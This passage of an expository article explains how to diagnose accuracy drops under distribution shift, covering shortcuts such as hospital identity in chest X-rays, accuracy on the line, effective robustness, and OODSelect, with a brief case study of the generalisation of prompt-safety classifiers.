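In tabular data, changed relations seem to be the usual cause of a gap. Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A changed relation was the main cause in most of them (they report both 80% and 87.2%). They suspect this happens because variables are missing. A table of nine facts about a person leaves out much that affects income, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what is needed to label it. Their data cover only economics and traffic, so the proportion could differ in medicine.

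Liu and colleagues then looked for the missing variable in the Puerto Rico case. They fitted a model to each place and found that the two models' predictions differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency to the data. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for a move from California to South Dakota. They also found that labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans in the group where predictions differed most improved accuracy more than data from 250 chosen at random.

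The cause of the gap can be different for one group, and an average over everyone can hide this. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach by first looking for subgroups that lose a lot of accuracy, then testing which variables can explain the loss in all of them.

### When the distributions barely overlap

The decomposition depends on having comparable cases from both hospitals. Suppose a team has 10,000 images from the old hospital, and the domain classifier can identify the source of all but 50 with certainty. The comparison then uses only about 50 images, and accuracy measured on them can have a margin of error as large as 14 percentage points. Cai and colleagues say the decomposition is not valid when there is no overlap at all. Medical images from different scanners often have almost no overlap.

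A team can still compare cases by a coarser description, such as the patient's age and the type of scan. But the "changed relation" then covers every difference the description leaves out, including the scanner. An accurate domain classifier does not prove that there is a problem either. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) points out that measuring a change in the inputs does not show whether the change affects performance.

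The method also works only for scores that are averages over single examples. This excludes worst-group accuracy, as Cai and colleagues note. It also excludes AUC, a common measure in medicine, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

### How shortcuts produce a gap

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Relying on one can reduce accuracy much more than a change in appearance does. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six kinds of network to tell men from women in photographs, and treated hair colour as a feature that should not matter. On hair colours absent from training, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. In another test, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training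 photographs, and the correlation was reversed in the test photographs. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so a score this far below that is a strong sign that the networks were relying on hair colour.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that ordinary training can produce a model that uses a shortcut even when a reliable feature predicts the answer perfectly. They give two reasons. The first is geometric. If the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the model needs the reliable feature only for the few exceptions, and it can fit those with smaller weights. The second is that training proceeds in small steps. Early steps give weight to any feature that correlates with the answer, and later steps remove that weight very slowly.

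### The pneumonia study

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, traced a gap to a shortcut of this kind. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They kept training and test patients separate and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table shows each network's AUC.

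| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled data, but only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. Its AUC in Indiana is 0.815, so it seems to have the worst problem when compared with its pooled score. Finding the cause of that drop requires explaining why the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC within either hospital.

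AUC is calculated from pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. Based on the published figures, nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set combine a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, and got an AUC of 0.861. For its pooled AUC to reach 0.931, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of those cross-hospital pairs correctly.

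Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from an inflated ID score. The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of its training hospitals, and its score there was the highest of the three. (Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences between the networks there could be due to chance.)

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were an especially strong clue, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

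This shows the shortcut was available. To test whether networks used it, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on pooled data and 0.683 in Indiana.

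The rise on pooled data is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. It is less certain that this made them worse in Indiana, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap.

The shortcut does not explain every drop in the table. The network trained only on NIH data could not have learned that Mount Sinai has more pneumonia, yet its AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues mention two other differences between the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and X-rays there were labelled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The labelling difference is a form of concept shift.

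A model trained and tested at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Some shortcuts may produce no gap. For example, a collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) warns that benchmarks can also miss such problems.

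### Available or used?

Many models encode where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten large networks that turn tissue images into numerical features for other classifiers, and found that all ten strongly encoded the medical centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of all but one could be used to identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy.

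But a classifier built on those features might ignore the centre. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that evidence is stronger when the tissue stays the same and only the scanner changes. If the prediction for a slide changes when a technician rescans it on another machine, the scanner must have caused the change.

Where rescanning is impossible, the pattern of errors can help identify the cause. De Jong and colleagues found that the classifiers systematically confused images of one cancer type with images of other types from the same centre. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) compares the weights a model uses for its diagnosis with those that would identify the scanner. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measure whether an image's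 features lie closer to those of the same tissue type from another centre or to those of another tissue type from the same centre. Across 20 networks, those that did better on this measure tended to lose less accuracy to shortcuts.

Removing a shortcut can be risky even when the model does use it. According to the review, the scanner or hospital may also be related to disease severity or how patients were referred, so forcing a model to ignore it can discard real medical information.

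### A diagnosis from start to finish

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) goes through all these steps for safety classifiers that flag malicious prompts (harmful requests to a language model or attempts to hijack it). It combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers are linear models that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

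Fomin tested a classifier based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together and tests on each fifth in turn, and got an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each test used a dataset left out of training, as in leave-one-domain-out testing. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Greater difficulty does not fully explain the lower accuracy on the left-out datasets. Six datasets have their own test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without the dataset's other prompts in the training data. Without those prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The two scores for a dataset come from different samples of it, but a difference in difficulty between the samples is unlikely to explain a 25-point drop.

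An obvious possible cause was that the model had learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so for those, recognising the dataset was enough to give the answer. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. But this can't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

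Fomin next looked for individual shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal numbers into more interpretable features. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset could reduce its weight to less than half. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.6 keeps only 30% and counts as a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, raising it from 30% to 70% of the original weight raises the share from 14% to 56%.

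Removing Llama's 14 shortcut features lowered the average AUC on left-out datasets with both kinds of prompt only from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Other features seem to carry much of the same information.

Seven standard fixes, including domain-adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the data, changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from deleting the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset, whereas deleting 16 random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies a malicious prompt, so removing one damages the other.

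Part of the loss in accuracy may be easier to fix, by changing the cut-off score for flagging a prompt. The best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, but the accuracy figures all use 0.5. Choosing a better cut-off requires labelled prompts from the new source, as does adding that source to the training data. Accuracy was 94.5% when the source was in the training data and 69.1% when it was not.

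### Causes, tests and remedies

A gap can have several of these causes at once, so a team may need more than one of the tests below.

| Cause | Test that reveals it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The new data are harder for any model | A model trained at the new site also scores low there | Improve the inputs, for example with a better scanner |
| More of the hard cases that the training data already cover | The old accuracies, applied to the new mix, reproduce the drop | Reweight the training data to match the new mix |
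| Cases that were rare or absent in training | Errors concentrate in inputs that a domain classifier confidently assigns to the new site | Collect and label more of these cases |
| A missing variable that differs between sites | Accuracy falls on comparable cases, and recovers when the variable is added | Add the variable, or label local data and retrain |
| A different labelling rule | The same experts label a sample from both sites and disagree with one site's labels | Agree on a rule and relabel |
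| A cut-off that does not suit the new site | AUC within the new site holds up while accuracy falls | Reset the cut-off using labelled local cases |
| A shortcut that identifies the source | The pooled score is far above the score within each source, and the gap shrinks when the answers are equally frequent at every source | Balance the answers across sources, then test at an outside site |
| A shortcut that exists at every site | Accuracy falls on cases without the cue, such as untreated patients with no chest tube | Collect cases in which the cue and the answer disagree |

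## Comparing models by their gaps

A gap can be small because a model does well on new data or because it does badly on old data. A tumour classifier that guesses at random on every patch scores 50% at both the old hospitals and the new one, so its gap is zero. The trained classifiers in Camelyon17-WILDS had a gap of 22.9 points, but they still classified 70.3% of the new hospital's patches correctly. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore mean choosing the random classifier.

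A team that only wants the most accurate model for one new hospital should compare the models' accuracies there and can ignore the gap. The gap matters when the team wants to know whether one way of building models withstands a shift better than another. To judge that, the team needs to know how much accuracy a model with a given in-distribution accuracy normally loses.

### Accuracy on the line

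Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from old methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks. They trained many models on the same distribution, tested them on held-out ID data and on OOD data, and plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. This pattern is called accuracy on the line.

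The line is straightest on a stretched scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100% or below 0%, so a straight line in percentages must fail somewhere. The ImageNet-V2 line in an earlier section, 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points, gives a negative score to any model below 18.2%. Miller and colleagues therefore use the probit scale. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. The probit of an accuracy is the *z* that gives this probability, written Φ⁻¹. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a gain from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84.1%. The line is then

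Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*,

with slope *a* and intercept *b*. The table shows how well such lines fit. R² is the share of the variation in the models' OOD scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data and shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
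| CIFAR-10, same classes from another image collection (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Household objects, changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife, new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife, new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Even with an R² of 0.88, models with similar in-distribution accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy. Suppose the OOD scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, the standard deviation around the line is 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05, or about 1.7 percentage points for a model near 70%. With an R² of 0.881 it is about 6 points, and with 0.536 about 12. A line that fits well over a wide range of models can therefore be useless for choosing between two good ones.

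Where the fit is good, most choices developers make only move a model along the line. Miller and colleagues varied model size, the training algorithm and the strength of regularization (penalties that keep a model simple). They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. The points stayed on the same line each time, with an R² of 0.99.

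### What the slope means

Miller and colleagues also give a simple theory in which such a line appears. There are two equally common classes. The inputs in each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud of width σ, centred on a point μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the width by γ, and pushes the two centres a distance β in opposite directions along a random line, Δ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so the probit of its accuracy is the distance from a centre to the decision boundary, measured in cloud widths. After the shift, the probit is

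(α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last term depends on how closely the random push lines up with the classifier's weights. In *d* dimensions that overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, so for inputs with many thousands of dimensions the term almost vanishes. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, the factor by which the shift weakens the signal relative to the noise, and the line is the same for every linear classifier. If the centres move to 70% of their old distance and the clouds keep their width, the slope is 0.7 and a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets 81.5% on the shifted data.

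The theory is much simpler than any real shift. The line it predicts always passes through 50% on both axes, while real lines also have an intercept. Since α and γ are positive, the predicted line also cannot slope downward.

It does predict some failures correctly. If the noise in the new data has a different shape from the spread of the old data, some classifiers should lose more accuracy than others, and their accuracies should no longer fall close to a line. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. With equal, independent noise on every pixel, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

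### Effective robustness

The gap changes along a line even though the line stays the same. Take an invented line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6.

| ID accuracy (%) | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy on the line (%) | 35.5 | 56.3 | 71.0 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| Gap (points) | 24.5 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 5.8 |

If a developer raises ID accuracy from 90% to 95% by collecting more of the same data, the gap will shrink by 5 points. Every other model on the line would gain as much from the same increase, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of special robustness.

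Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a measure that allows for this. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above the value that the line gives for its ID accuracy:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(*a* · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*).

The line comes from a baseline set of models, usually ones trained in the ordinary way (ERM). Suppose model A scores 90% on ID data and 71% on OOD data. The probit of 90% is 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55, which converts back to 71%, so model A is on the line. Model B scores 85% on ID data and 70% on OOD data. The probit of 85% is 1.04, for which the line gives 0.33, or 63%. Model B's effective robustness is therefore 70 − 63 = 7 points.

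Model A is still the better choice for the new site by one point, if the test set is large enough to establish a difference that small. Model B is more interesting to researchers because it is 0.19 above the line on the probit scale. If its developers could raise its ID accuracy to 90% and keep that margin, it would score about 77% on the OOD data.

Guessing can distort this measure too. Suppose the task has ten equally common classes, so random guesses are right 10% of the time, and model A guesses at random on a tenth of the questions.

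| Model | ID (%) | OOD (%) | Gap | Line gives (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 71.0 | 19.0 | 71.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| A, with a tenth of its answers guessed | 82.0 | 64.9 | 17.1 | 58.9 | 6.0 |
| Guesses only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Guessing lowers model A's ID and OOD accuracy, yet gives it 6 points of effective robustness. This happens because mixing in guesses moves a model along a straight line in percentages, while the baseline is curved in percentages. Model B's lead also looks less impressive by comparison, since guesses that lowered model A's ID accuracy to 85% would leave its OOD accuracy at 67.2%, already 4 points above the baseline. Miller and colleagues point out this loophole themselves. They recommend publishing both accuracies and a scatter plot of comparable models, and they expect a method presented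 as adding robustness to raise OOD accuracy beyond what ordinary training achieves.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

On Camelyon17-WILDS, ID and OOD accuracy show no linear relationship. Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of network on it from scratch, and those with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs for each kind of network did not remove the spread, but strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced it considerably.

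Part of the spread may come from the test set, whose patches come from only ten slides. A network that mishandles one slide's stain can get thousands of similar patches wrong. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few photographs. OOD accuracy then varied more from model to model, and the effect was much larger than when they filled the training set with copies.

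D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that many different models can fit the training data and do equally well on a held-out ID test, yet behave very differently on shifted data. An arbitrary detail, such as the random starting point, decides which of these models a training run produces.

A wide spread is still better than a line that slopes downward, because with a downward slope, the usual practice of choosing the model with the best ID score would mean choosing the one with the worst OOD score. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, studied 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They found several patterns, but no case in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse on the OOD data. Their choice of models may explain this. Salaudeen,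 Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, cite 2023 work by Teney and colleagues, who tested a more diverse selection of models and found other patterns, including inverse ones, on some real datasets. Ordinary training tends to produce models that behave similarly, so a study that includes only such models can miss those that have lower ID accuracy but do better on OOD data.

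### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Accuracy on the line can be read as good news, because if OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, developers can improve both by working on ID accuracy, which is easy to measure. Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, call the line a useful tool for model selection. Tests of specialised training methods also support this approach. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on their seven image collections and found that none clearly beat carefully implemented ERM. According to Miller and colleagues, earlier tests of adversarial training, data augmentation and other interventions found no improvement over ERM on ImageNet-V2 or the satellite images.

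Miller and colleagues do not conclude that developers should work only on ID accuracy, because some shifts have no line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because most of the benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. They call such a benchmark misspecified because it cannot test what researchers use it to test.

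An invented example shows why. Suppose a reliable feature gives the right answer for 80% of images everywhere, and a shortcut gives it for 95% of the training images. One model never uses the shortcut, one uses it for a random half of the images, and one always uses it. The table compares two new sites, one where the shortcut is right for 85% of images and one where it is right for 40%.

| Images judged by the shortcut | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy, shortcut 85% right | OOD accuracy, shortcut 40% right |
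|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Half | 87.5 | 82.5 | 60.0 |
| All | 95.0 | 85.0 | 40.0 |

At the site where the shortcut still works fairly well, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, and the model that relies only on the shortcut does best. At the other site, the order is reversed. The reversal happens when the shortcut's accuracy falls below 80%, the accuracy of the reliable feature. Even a shortcut that is right 70% of the time lowers accuracy when a model uses it in place of the reliable feature.

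The published conditions have the same form. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), showed that a dataset can test for reliance on shortcuts if the correlation between shortcut and answer is reversed on the OOD data, or if the shortcut's signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise. Datasets with a reversal do not show a strong positive relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and applies them to the leading benchmarks, most of which still show this relation, known as accuracy on the line. To find better benchmarks, it suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

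*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) summarises a distinction from earlier work between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, such as photographs from a new camera, but the process that links inputs to answers stays the same. In a correlation shift, a shortcut weakens or reverses. Ordinary training can do as well as any other method under diversity shift and fail badly under correlation shift, so a ranking of methods under one kind of shift may not hold under the other.

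*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Methods designed to remove shortcuts tend to do well when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between domains. They have less of an advantage on collections like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's, where the shifts are subtle and involve many features at once. In one experiment, the shortcut is the colour of handwritten digits. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% on the OOD data, the best specialised method 74.5%, and a model that saw only grey images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.5% and 93.0%. The additional data from the training distribution reduced the best specialised method's lead over ERM from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5.

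A harmful shift may not show up in average accuracy, even when the test set includes it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method meant to find features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training domain. The task is text classification with a shortcut tied to actors.

| Test examples | ERM accuracy (%) | IRM accuracy (%) |
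|---|---|---|
| Without the shortcut | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Shortcut agrees with the answer | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Shortcut contradicts the answer | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Simple average | 73.4 | 70.4 |

ERM is 3 points more accurate on average, because its gains from the shortcut in one row offset its losses in another, but it is almost 10 points less accurate where the shortcut misleads. Which model is better depends on how often the shortcut will mislead in use. The average in the last row is based on the shortcut misleading for exactly a third of the texts.

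Stanford HAI lists three recommendations from the 2025 paper: prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and don't select models by tests that differ from the intended use. The first is useful for testing a method for removing shortcuts, but less helpful to a team that needs to know how its model will perform at the next hospital. Benchmarks chosen because they break the trend cannot show how often real deployments break it. If the next hospital differs mainly in its camera, a benchmark that clearly follows the trend may be a more realistic guide.

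A team can plot its own models' ID scores against their OOD scores at a site it has already tested, but a handful of models gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. With ten models and a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. The correlation also applies only to that site and to scores averaged over all its patients.

### Searching for the cases where better models do worse

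OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy over a whole test set but fall on part of it. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. On 60 of every 100 OOD images, they score 60%, 75% and 90%, and on the other 40 they score 80%, 75% and 70%. Their overall OOD accuracies are 68%, 75% and 82%, which rise with ID accuracy, even though the most accurate model overall is the least accurate on 40% of the images.

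In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues describe an algorithm, OODSelect, that searches for such subsets without being told what the images have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and record each one's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
2. Record in a large table which models get which OOD examples right.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, *S*, and give every example a weight between 0 and 1.
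4. Adjust the weights in small steps to make the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*.
5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the selection.

The models are split at random, with 60% used to choose the examples, 20% to compare settings and 20% for the final measurement. The search fails if better models do better on nearly every kind of example, because then no large subset with a negative correlation exists.

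Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. The correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays and −0.99 on a subset of 30,000. (For the subset of 55,000, the paper's results table, which uses repeated resampling, lists −0.46 with a standard error of 0.14.)

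An obvious objection is that these subsets break the trend because they were chosen to do so. Salaudeen and colleagues compare them with two other subsets of the same size, one chosen at random and one containing the examples that the most models get wrong. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Share selected | Correlation, all examples | Selected | Random | Most misclassified |
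|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife, one camera | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

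(The two hospitals here are not the one where Miller and colleagues found no line.)

The random subsets show that the reversal doesn't come from using fewer examples, but nobody would expect a random subset to break the trend, so the comparison with misclassified examples is more informative. For chest X-rays, toxic comments and hospital 4, using only misclassified examples leaves the trend almost intact, so difficulty cannot explain the reversal. For everyday objects and wildlife, it nearly reproduces the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation for misclassified examples as close to zero, but this is true mainly of small subsets. In some of those, no model gets any example right, so there is no variation in accuracy to correlate.

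The results on held-out models address the objection more directly. If OODSelect had only exploited chance errors by the models used for selection, the pattern would have disappeared in other models. It persisted, and in the chest X-ray data it did so, though more weakly, even when the two groups of models had different designs. But the researchers held out only models, not images. Their test shows that the pattern extends to other models on these X-rays, but not whether it would appear in the next 55,000 patients at the same hospital.

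The results also depend on how one measures correlation. A few very poor models can dominate the usual coefficient, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, and report the same conclusions. The rank correlation is negative for five of the subsets in the table, but it is 0.28 for hospital 5 and 0.35 for the sketches.

Better models can do worse on a set containing three quarters of chest X-rays without doing worse for three quarters of the patients. Suppose a weaker model gets 72 of 100 X-rays right and a stronger one gets 82. On 23 of the X-rays, the stronger model gets 20 right and the weaker one gets 7. On another 57, each gets 50 right. On the last 20, the stronger model gets 12 right and the weaker one gets 15. Without the first 23, the stronger model has 62 of 77 right and the weaker one has 65. The relation between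 overall accuracy and accuracy on the remaining X-rays is therefore negative for 77% of the X-rays, but the group in which the stronger model does worse makes up only 20%.

Label errors are another possible explanation, besides shortcuts. When a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it. An algorithm that selects examples on which better models fail will therefore collect mislabelled ones. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the comparison with misclassified examples rules out general label noise. But weak models will often match a wrong label by luck, so a mislabelled example need not be among the most misclassified.

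The selected X-rays share some features, which is some evidence for a real pattern. A group of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. The two sets also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A hospital can check a finding like this on new patients, which it cannot do with a list of 55,000 image numbers. Most of the other datasets lack the information needed for such a description, and attempts to generate one with language models gave inconsistent results.

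The preprint's summary says that accuracy on the line "is often" an artefact of pooling different examples. In the published version, Salaudeen and colleagues changed this to "can be", which fits the evidence better. For the sketches, the largest subset that qualified was 6% of the data.

### What pre-training changes

All of this concerns models trained only on the ID data. Researchers first train most current models on a much larger collection, then fine-tune them (train them further) on the task itself. The larger collection may contain information about the shift. If it does, the random push Δ in Miller and colleagues' theory is no longer independent of the model's weights, and the model can end up above the line.

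In experiments by Miller and colleagues, whether pretraining on ImageNet changed the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy depended on the task. Pretrained networks were more accurate on both ID and OOD data in every case. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, they were further up the same line as networks trained from scratch, so pretraining gave them no effective robustness. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

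Models used without fine-tuning depart further from the line. ImageNet has classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10, so Miller and colleagues could apply ImageNet networks directly to the original CIFAR-10 test set and a newer copy of it. There was no reason to expect these networks to do better on one set than the other. Their points fell closer to the diagonal than those of CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that the shift itself causes part of the usual gap. The points were still below the diagonal, so the newer photographs also seem harder for such networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

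Fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards the line. Miller and colleagues cite a study that tracked models during fine-tuning and found that they gained accuracy but lost effective robustness. Model B may therefore not keep its whole lead if it is fine-tuned to 90% ID accuracy.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, also behave differently on the subsets OODSelect picks out. Without fine-tuning, their accuracy there rose with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 for everyday objects to 1.00 for tumour patches. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness to shortcuts, because for these models neither the ID set nor the OOD set is the training distribution, or else both were in the training data.

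Recent models for tabular data show the same mixture of higher accuracy and persistent gaps. A tabular foundation model trains in advance on a huge number of tables, many or all of them artificial. It then uses the labelled rows of a new table as context to predict the missing labels without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three datasets from TableShift, an older benchmark. The gaps in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. They were smallest for predicting who votes in the southern United States from data on other regions, a task on which most models had an ID AUC of 0.88 to 0.90. They were largest for predicting high levels of lead in children's blood when the households differed in poverty from those in the training data.

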